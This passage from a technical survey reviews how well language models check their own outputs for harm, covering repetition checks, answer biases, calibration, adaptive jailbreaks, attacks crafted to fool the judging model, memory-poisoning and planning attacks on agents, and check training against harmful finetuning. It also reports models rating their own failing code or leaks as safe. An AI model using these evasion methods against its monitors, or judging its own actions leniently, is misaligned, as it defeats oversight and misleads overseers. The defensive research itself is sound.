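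Phute and colleagues had reported that the check question caught 98% of harmful responses with 9% false alarms. In a test on about ten times as many answers, with the same model and much the same question, the check caught a smaller share of harmful responses and raised false alarms far more often.

### Does domain shift explain the result?

Some evidence suggests that PARDEN's repetition check depends on refusal training. The check almost always failed with Mistral-7B, which the researchers describe as not safety-aligned. In four of five tests, it could catch 90% of harmful texts only by flagging every benign one as well. A model can also refuse to repeat a text that it doesn't classify as harmful. When asked to judge a text full of murderous threats, for example, Claude 2.1 replied that it lacked the context to do so, but it refused to repeat the text.

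Other results are harder to explain this way.

- The repeat prompt included four short examples of harmless text, while the check question came with none. Without the examples, PARDEN's AUC was at most 0.941, which removes about half of its advantage. With only the first 5 to 40 tokens repeated and no examples, it did worse than the check question.
- On a second set of harmful texts, mostly insults and threats, the check question flagged only 1.81% of benign answers while catching 90% of the harmful ones. PARDEN flagged 0.36%. Classification was just as unfamiliar a format there, so the format alone can't account for the 24.8%.
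- Mistral was much worse than Llama 2 at classification as well. On the same answers, it had to flag 82.0% of the benign ones to catch 90% of the harmful ones. If refusal training does nothing for classification, it is not obvious why the model with more of it did so much better, although the two models differ in other ways.

In one comparison with Claude as the judge, the check question did better, by 1.09% to 1.27%. This is effectively a tie, because the difference is one answer in 552.

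In the experiment, repetition separated these answers better than one particular check question did. This doesn't establish that domain shift was the reason, because the two methods also differ in their examples and in how much output they use (one token for the check, dozens for PARDEN). A more direct test would be to train the model to answer the check question and see whether the gap closes. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding classification to safety training.

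### Leaning towards "yes", "no" or the last option

A model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question for reasons other than its judgement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested models in English, German and Polish and found that they leaned towards "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced this bias, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

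If a model tends to answer "no", a self-check that asks "Is this harmful?" will miss some harm, and one that asks "Is this safe?" will cause false alarms.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models still lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on moral dilemmas, over 1.35 million trials. A "yes" can reflect the model's judgement, the word itself and its place in the list of options. To separate the three, Huang reversed the question (approve or oppose), swapped the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Huang scored the strength of each bias from 0 to 1.

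- Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a further 0.21 towards the option printed last.
- GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no pull towards either word. But it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, even when the labels were A and B. Swapping the words or their order would not reveal this.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small biases. With reasoning off, the same model had several.

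All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias, and the newest models were not the least biased. However, moral dilemmas are designed to be hard to decide, and such biases probably affect judgments of plainly harmful text less.

The evidence on whether reasoning reduces bias is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the order of information strongly affects models with fewer than 32 billion parameters but barely affects reasoning models. Huang found that reasoning changed the biases without removing them. Most self-check experiments use small models without reasoning, where the problem is likely to be worst.

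If a model is biased towards "no" by the same amount on every text, the bias lowers d by a constant, and lowering the threshold by that constant corrects it. A single threshold can't correct a bias that varies from text to text.

### Rewording the question

To test how much the rest of the prompt matters, Zhang wrote 12 versions of a prompt that asked whether a response was harmful, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used these prompts to judge six models' responses to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the version. Even versions that differed only in phrasing, with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role, produced a gap of up to 20.1 percentage points.

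Most of this instability came from copyright requests, where the share judged harmful varied by 39.6 points. It varied by 5.4 points or less in every other category, including 3.5 for cybercrime and none for harassment. The wording seems to matter most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm. No human labelled the responses, so the experiment can't show which version was most accurate.

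Rewording the text being judged can change the verdict too. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that paraphrases caused large swings in the scores of six guard models. Training the models to score paraphrases alike cut the variation by about 58%.

### Whether the scores can be trusted as probabilities

To measure how well calibrated a model is, researchers sort its verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error:

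ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. If a model is 95% confident about every text and correct on 80% of them, its calibration error is 15%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error for nine guard models, which give verdicts the same way a self-check does. The lowest average error among them was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. The models were typically overconfident, and their calibration was worse on attacks. On jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard still classified well but had a calibration error of 34.9%. A threshold a developer chose on ordinary traffic may therefore work quite differently on attacks.

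Liu and colleagues tried two fixes that need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides d by a constant, which makes an overconfident model less confident. Contextual calibration runs the check question on a blank text and subtracts the resulting d from every other score, which removes a constant bias towards one answer. Contextual calibration reduced the average error on prompts from 28.5% to 25.8% for Llama Guard but raised it from 14.4% to 24.1% for WildGuard.

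Both repairs can make the number more meaningful to someone choosing a threshold, but neither can make a check better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. They leave the texts in the same order from least to most harmful, so the achievable pairs of true and false positive rates stay the same.

Recent guard models still have this problem, though it is not inevitable. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers but had less reliable confidence scores. The best-calibrated model in its comparison had an average error of 8.75%. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an error of 4.3% for a small guard model that scores without reasoning.

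Good calibration lets a service hand off doubtful cases to a person or a stronger model. When Na's guard model handed off the half of cases it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Poor calibration can make this expensive. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard model trained without a calibration step would have handed off most of its cases.

Reasoning before the verdict makes the scores more extreme. Chegini and colleagues read the score after each token of a model's reasoning about a harmless prompt and found that the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. When wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as correct ones, no threshold can separate them. In the reasoning guard model that Na tested, 99.8% of scores were almost exactly 0 or 1.

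The same thing happens in chat models that weren't trained on the check question. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B slightly, from 80.5% to 81.8%, but at the 1% false positive limit it cut the share of harmful items caught from 36.1% to 24.1%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning gave 82.2% accuracy and caught 33.0% of harmful items at the same limit.

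## What the check reads, and how prompt-only checks fail under attack

The software can ask the model to judge the user's query, the finished response or both, and it can ask in the conversation that produced the response or in a new one. These choices determine how much of the attacker's writing reaches the judging model, and they affect the cost of the check.

### Query, response or both

| Text judged | What the attacker controls | Cost |
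|---|---|---|
| Query | All of it | A short text to read, and no answer to write if the check blocks the query |
| Response | Nothing directly, but the query influences what the model writes | A full answer to write, even if the check then blocks it, and that answer to read |
| Both | The query directly and the response indirectly | A full answer to write, and the longest text to read |

Writing the answer takes most of the time. In *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024) report that their models took about 20 minutes to write 100 answers and about 2 minutes to judge 100 texts.

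A response check has more information than a query check, because a query doesn't show whether the model will refuse it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) measured the difference on 6,998 pairs of queries and responses, of which 3.56% were harmful. It scored classifiers by how precise their flags were across all thresholds. Guessing scores about 0.036 on this measure, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A finetuned version of Llama Guard scored 0.052 from the query alone and 0.885 with the response. This version was always trained with the response included, so a classifier trained on queries alone might do better than 0.052.

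### Three settings against one attack

Brown and colleagues compared all three options using 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones written by GPT-4. Each harmful instruction ended with an adversarial suffix that a program had optimised to make the answering model comply. Without a check, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B, 89% against Mistral-7B and 45% against Llama 2.

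They then asked several models whether the text was safe. Of the judges in this table, only the guard model Llama Guard 2 had been trained to make this kind of check. The figures are attack success rates when Vicuna wrote the answers.

| Judge | Query | Response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | not tested | 21% |

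The Vicuna row is a self-check in the strict sense, because the same model writes and judges the answers. Llama 2 did about as well on its own answers, with success rates of 0%, 1% and 2%.

Llama 3 did better than Llama Guard 2, which is a finetuned version of Llama 3. Brown and colleagues suggest that the finetuning made the model more likely to misjudge text that looks unnatural. Their scores imply that adding a suffix modestly reduced the number of harmful queries Llama Guard 2 caught, from 98 of 100 to between 89 and 92.

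Newer guard models can also do badly on unfamiliar attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% accurate on new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy differed by only 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop isn't inevitable. Two of the ten models sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking it.

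Brown and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal words. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, warn that keyword rules like this often misjudge answers. A useless answer with no refusal words would count as a successful attack, so the 95% attack success rate for undefended Vicuna may be too high. The rates near zero are more reliable, because the check blocked almost everything.

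### Flagging the suffix instead of the harm

The results for harmless queries raise a bigger doubt about what the judges detected. The four general-purpose judges (Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4) flagged at most 2% of harmless queries without a suffix. When Brown and colleagues added a suffix optimised against Vicuna, GPT-4 flagged 68% and the other three flagged all of them. When the suffix was only the meaningless placeholder text from which the optimisation starts, Vicuna still flagged 91%, Llama 2 flagged 11%, and Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none.

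The four judges' near-perfect scores under attack don't show that they detected harm in the attacked queries, because a filter that blocked any query ending in garbled text would have done about as well. The judges can detect harm in plain queries, since they flagged every harmful query that had no suffix.

These false alarms would rarely affect ordinary users, who don't append optimised text to their questions. Whether they are errors is also debatable, since the suffix is itself part of an attack. More importantly, the result may not carry over to attacks written in normal prose, which contain no garbled text for the check to detect.

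### Attacks that target the judge as well

The first attack targeted only the model that writes the answer. Brown and colleagues also built attacks meant to mislead the judge too. For a query check, they optimised the added text against both models. For a response check, the attacker can't write the text being judged, so they got the answering model to include misleading text in its answer.

The table gives the results when Vicuna was both writer and judge, using the most successful attack in each setting.

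| Text judged | Success when only the writer is targeted | Harmful answers written when both are targeted | Harmful answers that pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0% | 61% | 59% |
| Response | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Both | 3% | 57% | 49% |

These rates are still below the 95% for Vicuna without a check, but the last two columns show that the check itself blocked very little. Most of the drop came from the attack's double task, because text that also has to mislead the judge is less effective at making the writer comply. Brown and colleagues conclude from the lower rates that the defence helps even when attacked. However, a better attack could reduce the drop, and they say that theirs were not the strongest possible.

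Attacks succeeded less often against other judges. With GPT-4 as judge, the highest attack success rate was 10%, which came when it read both the query and Vicuna's response. Reading both texts helped against the attack that worked through the response. When Vicuna was the judge and read both, 80% of the answers were harmful but only 21% passed the check.

This kind of optimisation normally requires access to a model's weights, which are public for open-weight models. Against a closed model, an attacker has to use text optimised on another model, which may not work. A simpler method is to plant instructions in the text being judged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that such instructions can lead LLM judges to return favourable verdicts. A response check keeps the user's words from the judge only if the answering model doesn't repeat them.

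### The same conversation or a fresh one

After the model has answered, the software can ask the check question as a follow-up in the same conversation. This takes little extra compute because the service can reuse the KV cache, the computations it stored while processing the conversation. The software can instead copy the response into a new conversation. The model then has to process the response again, but the new conversation can leave out the user's message, including any attack template.

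It also changes how the model rates the text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They presented the same piece of work in three ways:

- in a new conversation, as part of the user's message;
- in the same conversation, with a follow-up question about what the model had just produced;
- in a single reply, in which the model produced the work and then rated it.

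Models often rated their own work as safer or more correct when they judged it in a follow-up question or within the same reply than when they judged it in a new conversation. When GPT-5 rated its own code patches, the AUC for separating working patches from failing ones was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 with a follow-up question and 0.89 within a single reply. The ratings rose most for patches that failed. In one test with insecure code, this bias made a model five times more likely to approve a patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

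Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. In a new conversation, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias appeared when the conversation itself implied that the model was the author. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

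A developer can easily miss this bias, because many tests of self-checks use a fixed set of harmful answers that the model didn't write. The bias was strongest when models judged work they had just produced, and it often vanished when the researchers substituted another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rated GPT-5's patches with an AUC of 0.99 in all formats. Gemma-2-9b-it called 99.2% of its "previous responses" harmful, but this result may be too optimistic because the model hadn't written those responses.

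Khullar and colleagues mostly studied code and computer use in short, simple scenarios, so the size of the effect on harmful chat answers is uncertain. Still, running the check in a new conversation avoids the problem and only requires the model to read one answer again.

### Do models go easy on their own writing?

Even in a new conversation, a model might favour text in its own style. Researchers call this self-preference, and most of the evidence for it concerns the quality of answers, not their harmfulness. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) asked models to rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and every model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. The two GPT models showed the strongest bias, and the Qwen models showed it even though their answers were the weakest in the group.

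A model that rates its own work highly can also be right. Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the outside judges also ranked Opus first, and its scores for its own answers were almost unbiased.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier studies mistook the errors of unsure judges for self-preference. A judge that is unsure which of two answers is better often chooses wrongly, and some of those errors happen to favour its own answer. When the study repeated experiments from four well-known papers, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Once the study allowed for it, half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant, though some evidence of bias remained.

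*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, provides the most relevant test of whether models are lenient towards their own families when judging harm. Three frontier models graded responses from several models, including their own. There was no strong pattern of judges reporting fewer failures for their own family than the other judges did for that family.

Together with the results of Khullar and colleagues, this suggests that the setting in which a model judges an answer matters more than the answer's style. A model probably judges its own harmful answer about as strictly as anyone else's if it reads the answer as anonymous text. But moving the check to a new conversation doesn't remove blind spots that the writer and the judge share.

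### An attacker with ten attempts

Real attackers can read a refusal and try again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much this affects a response check combined with input hardening in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

Input hardening changes the prompt to make an attack less likely to work. The software marks the user's message as data that the model should not obey, and reminds the model of its safety obligations. The response check runs in a new conversation containing only the answer and an instruction to review it for harm, and the same model gives a one-word verdict.

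The researchers had first tried to save effort by hardening only the queries that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier did not flag 116 of the 300 harmful test queries, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. They dropped the classifier and applied both layers to every query.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 300 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. In the fixed test, each model received one prompt per behaviour. In the adaptive test, a third model, Mistral-7B, wrote a prompt and revised it after each reply until the attack succeeded or it had used ten attempts. It received only what a user would see, so a blocked answer looked like a refusal. A separate classifier decided which attacks had succeeded.

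To measure false refusals, they used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success, fixed prompts** | | |
| No defence | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Input hardening only | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Hardening and response check | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| **Attack success, ten attempts** | | |
| No defence | 74.3% | 47.7% |
| Hardening and response check | 45.0% | 11.7% |
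| **Harmless prompts refused** | | |
| No defence | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| By the hardened model itself | 13.2% | 24.0% |
| With the response check added | 19.6% | 25.6% |

On fixed prompts, hardening reduced attack success more than the check did. Hardening cut it by 15.7 percentage points on both models, and adding the check cut it by another 8.6 points on Qwen and 2.0 on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues credit the check with almost all of the layered defence's advantage, but they measure that advantage against a single form of hardening. On Qwen, combining two forms of hardening cut attack success by only about two more points, so the check was the better second layer.

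On Qwen, about 55 harmful answers got past the hardening, and the check stopped 26 of them, or 47%. On Llama it stopped 6 of 18. These rates are far below the 98% that Phute and colleagues reported for GPT 3.5 and Llama 2. One likely reason is that the harmful answers reaching the check are those the model gave despite a safety reminder. The model may have given them because it didn't recognise the harm, in which case it will also miss the harm when checking them.

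The check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen but only 4 of the 64 on Llama, where the hardened model itself caused the rest. These prompts are designed to provoke false refusals, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer.

### Why repeated attempts work

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

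1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 9.7% and ten attempts, this gives 64%. With p = 4.0%, it gives 34%. The measured rates were lower, at 45.0% and 11.7%, probably because some requests fail every time and others succeed easily. But the calculation shows that repeated attempts can get past a defence with no specific flaw if each attempt has a small chance of success.

An experiment on 100 of the behaviours supports this explanation. Bayoumi and colleagues hid Qwen's replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed. The attacker still defeated the layered defence on 41 behaviours, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the fixed test. When they repeated the normal attack with a new random seed, it again succeeded on 48, but the outcome changed for about a quarter of the individual behaviours.

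Luo and Han found the same effect with undisguised requests. They sent 100 harmful requests to undefended models, repeated each one, and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. Vicuna's success rate was 58% with 5 attempts and 98% with 80, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 5% to 9%. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts.

Tests with fixed prompts can also rank defences wrongly. On Llama, fixed-prompt attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time against marking the user's message as data and 8.0% against adding a safety reminder. The adaptive attacker succeeded 31.3% and 16.3% of the time, respectively.

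Under adaptive attack, the evidence for the response check is weaker on Llama than on Qwen. Bayoumi and colleagues did not test the combined hardening without the check against the adaptive attacker, so the closest comparison is between the layered defence and each form of hardening used on its own. The layered defence beat the better of these by 11.7 points on Qwen and by 4.7 points on Llama, where the difference could be due to chance.

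One prompt-only check, *SelfGrader* (2026), has apparently done much better. It takes its verdict from token probabilities, and the paper reports stable results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against three attacks that adapt to the model and the check. Another attack searched for a suffix that would directly mislead the check, but none of the resulting prompts got past it. That last test may have been easy, since the models in Brown and colleagues' experiments readily flagged any query with an optimised suffix.

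### Nine attacks on one model

In their September 2026 survey, *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues compared self-evaluation with other defences under the same conditions. They ran nine published attacks on the first 50 harmful instructions in AdvBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answers, and GPT-5-mini judged them, with manual verification. Self-evaluation lowered the average attack success rate from 34.00% to 17.78%.

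Results differ widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. Each percentage in this selection is out of 50 instructions, so one instruction is two percentage points.

| Attack | No defence | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN (evolves prompts by automated search) | 76% | 44% |
| CodeChameleon (disguises the request as code) | 62% | 22% |
| Cipher (encodes the request) | 40% | 0% |
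| TAP (a second model rewrites and selects prompts) | 40% | 38% |
| PAIR (a second model revises prompts after each reply) | 22% | 10% |
| GCG (adds an optimised suffix) | 0% | 0% |

Self-evaluation stopped every encoded request but did almost nothing against TAP. The suffix attack, the type Brown and colleagues used, failed against this model even without a defence. Their near-zero success rates therefore come from an attack that may no longer be the main threat, at least for models like this one.

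Attacks had lower average success rates against several other defences. A safety reminder in the prompt brought the average down to 6.44%, and PARDEN, which asks the model to repeat its answer, brought it down to 5.33%. But both defences refused far more harmless XSTest prompts than self-evaluation did. On Llama, the false refusal rate was 22.0% with the reminder, 17.6% with PARDEN and 5.2% with self-evaluation, compared with 8.0% for the undefended model. Since a check can only add refusals, the lower rate with self-evaluation is probably due to random variation between runs.

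On ordinary prompts, the average response time rose only slightly, from 13.64 to 14.40 seconds with Llama and from 72.44 to 73.33 seconds with Qwen3.5-4B.

The delay was much longer when Mia and colleagues attacked an agent, a system in which the model plans, stores memories and uses tools before it replies. Their three attacks targeted different parts of the system.

| Attack | Final success, without / with self-evaluation | Seconds per task, without / with self-evaluation |
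|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed (evolves prompts) | 25.00% / 0% | 338 / 573 |
| MINJA (plants false memories) | 17.31% / 0% | 33 / 104 |
| TRACE (manipulates planning) | 11.54% / 0% | 122 / 503 |

Self-evaluation was the slowest of the four defences tested here and the only one to prevent every harmful final answer. But 93.62% of the agent's plans were still unsafe under the planning attack, and 95.65% of its stored memories were unsafe under the memory attack. Blocking the final answer doesn't undo a tool call or delete a planted memory, so a check that protects a chatbot can fail to protect an agent.

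### Larger and newer models

Most of these attacks targeted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most evidence on larger and newer models comes from ordinary classification without an attacker. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) asked models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
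| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |

The larger Qwen model missed a third as many harmful items as the smaller one but raised slightly more false alarms. The two OpenAI models raised few false alarms but missed about a fifth to a quarter of the harmful items. Some of these misses may be disagreements about policy, because each benchmark defines harm in its own way, and the benchmarks include offensive statements and everyday moral judgements as well as dangerous requests.

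All four guard models that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because it had not been trained to detect some of the categories of harm in the test.

Llama-3.1-8B's result seems to conflict with that of Bayoumi and colleagues, where the same model's response check wrongly blocked only 4 answers to 250 harmless prompts, but the two tests differ in almost everything except the model. Hu's prompt offered two lettered options and mostly showed the model queries or statements, while the response check showed it an answer that a safety-trained model had already agreed to write. A model therefore has no single false positive rate that a developer could look up. In four of the combinations of model and benchmark that Hu tried, just swapping the letters of the two options switched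 Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse.

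## Training a model to answer the check question

If a prompt-only check performs badly, a developer can keep rewording the question or train the model to answer it. Jiang and Pan use this second method, check training, in MetaDefense. The trained model both answers users and checks itself, which takes half the memory of running it alongside a separate classifier.

### The training examples

Jiang and Pan start with 10,000 pairs of a query and an answer:

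- 2,500 harmful queries with harmful answers;
- 2,500 harmful queries with refusals;
- 5,000 harmless queries with ordinary answers, taken from Alpaca.

They use these pairs to train two checks. For the query check, they insert the question and the verdict between the query and the answer. For the partial-response check, they insert them at a random point in the answer. Suppose the query is "How do I boil an egg?" and the answer is "Place it in boiling water for eight minutes." Leaving out formatting, the two training texts would look like this, with the inserted words in bold:

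> How do I boil an egg? **Is this query harmful or harmless? It is 100% harmless** Place it in boiling water for eight minutes.

> How do I boil an egg? Place it in boiling **Is this response harmful or harmless? It is 100% harmless** water for eight minutes.

The check question always includes the words "It is 100%", which begin a sentence that the verdict completes. This format suits a base model.

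Each query-response pair gets its verdict from the group it belongs to, so nobody has to label the examples one by one. In the query check, all 5,000 harmful queries are labeled "harmful", even when a refusal follows, while in the partial-response check only the 2,500 harmful answers get that label. A refusal counts as a harmless response, so recognizing a harmful query isn't enough to get the second verdict right. None of the harmful queries in this training uses an attack template.

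When the service is running, the software blocks the query or stops the answer if the model gives "harmful" a higher probability than "harmless". Otherwise it removes the check question, and the model continues as if nobody had asked it.

### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text it should produce. Let x be the query and ŷ everything that follows it, including the inserted question and verdict. The loss is

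L(θ) = − Σ_(x, ŷ) Σ_t log P(ŷ_t | x, ŷ_<t; θ)

where θ stands for the trainable weights, ŷ_t for the token at position t and ŷ_<t for the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gives 10% adds 2.30. The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign. Minimising it as printed would make the correct tokens less probable, so this is almost certainly a misprint.

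The inner sum covers every token after the query, so the model learns to produce the answers as well as the verdicts, and 2,500 of those answers are harmful. In the partial-response examples, the harmful answer begins straight after the query, as it would in a live service. The training examples for harmful queries show the model complying as often as refusing, and LLaMA-2-7B trained on the data for 20 epochs.

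If someone switches the check off, the user may have little protection left. The training data contains both refusals and harmful answers, which push the model in opposite directions, and Jiang and Pan report no results for the trained model without its check. A provider could leave the check out by mistake, or anyone who obtained the weights could do so on purpose.

This risk may be avoidable. The model has to read harmful answers to learn to flag them, but it doesn't have to learn to write them. A developer could calculate the loss on only the verdict for examples with harmful answers, and on the whole text for refusals and harmless answers. Jiang and Pan do not test this.

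### The customer who uploads harmful examples

The test simulates a finetuning attack on a company that hosts its customers' finetuned models. The company first trains the model to answer the check question. A customer then uploads 1,000 samples for finetuning. By default, 100 of these are harmful and the other 900 come from an ordinary task: judging the sentiment of film reviews in SST2, sorting news articles in AGNews by topic, or solving mathematics problems in GSM8K.

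The 100 harmful samples pair new harmful queries with harmful answers. In each experiment, the customer wraps the queries in one of the four attack templates and later attacks the finetuned model with the same template. The customer has therefore finetuned the model to comply with that template before the attack, even if the company's training never covered it.

The customer chooses the finetuning data and the queries, but the company runs the software and still asks the check question. Finetuning changes the same weights that answer this question, so the check has to still work after finetuning. The test doesn't cover open-weight models that people run themselves, where an attacker can leave out the check.

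### The same check with and without training

Jiang and Pan tested whether the training was necessary by running the check on LLaMA-2-7B with and without the training. The customer's ordinary task was AGNews. The table gives the attack success rates, including those for the same model and task with no defence.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
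| No defence | 78.1% | 84.0% | 78.5% | 76.5% |
| Check without check training | 56.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Check with check training | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Training made the check much more effective, but even the untrained check lowered attack success rates by 10 to 21 percentage points compared with no defence. It seems to have stopped between 12% and 27% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

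The untrained model also seems to have blocked almost nothing harmless. Accuracy on the news task was at most 0.4 points lower than with no defence, and it would have dropped much more if the model had blocked many articles. The model apparently answered "harmless" to nearly everything. If its bias towards that word was similar on every text, a lower threshold for blocking would have caught more attacks without training. Jiang and Pan only report results for blocking when "harmful" is the more probable word, so the table may understate what prompting can do.

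Another weakness of the comparison is that the training data included 2,500 refusals, so the trained model may also have become better at refusing. This probably explains only a small part of the gap on the unseen templates. When Jiang and Pan gave LLaMA-2-7B ordinary supervised safety training and no check, attacks still succeeded 79.7% of the time with prefix injection, 67.4% with role play and 72.3% with refusal suppression. A cleaner test would run the untrained check on that safety-trained model.

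More importantly, LLaMA-2-7B is a base model that a customer had just finetuned on harmful answers. It had never learned to follow instructions, so it may not have treated the check question as a question. The ablation therefore doesn't show that prompting fails on an intact chat model. In the small test by Phute and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 flagged nearly all of its own harmful responses.

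It also doesn't show that finetuning a chat model to accept harmful instructions would make its untrained check unreliable. Zhao and colleagues found that such finetuning had little effect on a model's internal harmfulness signal. If a check question can still draw on that signal, a chat model might still judge harmfulness accurately after it has stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Self-correction on a chat model

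Jiang and Pan came closest to testing this when they compared check training with a self-correction method that needs no training, using the chat model Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. In the self-correction method, the model writes an answer, criticises it and then writes a new one. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (2024), which proposed the method, describes it as very effective against jailbreaks.

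They also tested backtracking, which trains the model to produce a special reset token and start again when its answer becomes unsafe. It doesn't use a check question. The customer's task was again AGNews, with 10% harmful samples. The first row comes from the paper's main results for the same model and task.

| Attack success rate | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
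| No defence | 53.8% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| Self-correction, no training | 29.0% | 55.4% | 69.6% | 64.7% |
| Backtracking | 13.7% | 42.9% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| Check with check training | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 13.3% |

Self-correction nearly halved the success of direct attacks but hardly affected role play. This is some evidence that a chat model's untrained judgement is unreliable after hostile finetuning. The evidence is only partial because self-correction relies on the model to act on its own criticism, whereas in a self-check, software acts on the verdict. The model could correctly call its first answer harmful and then write another harmful one. Earlier experiments found this kind of gap between what models recognise and what they do. The table covers only the final answers, so it can't show whether the criticism was wrong or the model ignored it.

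Backtracking has a similar problem. The model has to produce the reset token unprompted, in the middle of an answer it is already likely to continue, whereas a check question makes it give a verdict at a set point. This may explain why backtracking did so much worse on unseen templates despite its training, although the two methods also use different training data.

Self-correction was also slow. It took 3.39 seconds per query, compared with 0.37 seconds for the trained check, which can block a harmful query before the model writes anything.

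No one has yet tested how well a chat model answers a plain check question after a customer has finetuned it on harmful data, without any training on the question itself. It is therefore uncertain how much check training helps chat models.

### Does the wording still matter after training?

The wording of a prompt-only check can greatly change its results. Jiang and Pan tested whether this still happens after training, using LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and AGNews. One variant of the wording reversed the order to "harmless or harmful", and another dropped the words "It is 100%".

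| Attack success rate | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default question | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Reversed order | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| Without "It is 100%" | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 4.3% |

Dropping the phrase raised attack success by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Jiang and Pan conclude that the phrase makes the check more robust, but the effect is small and they report no repeated runs to show how much of it is chance.

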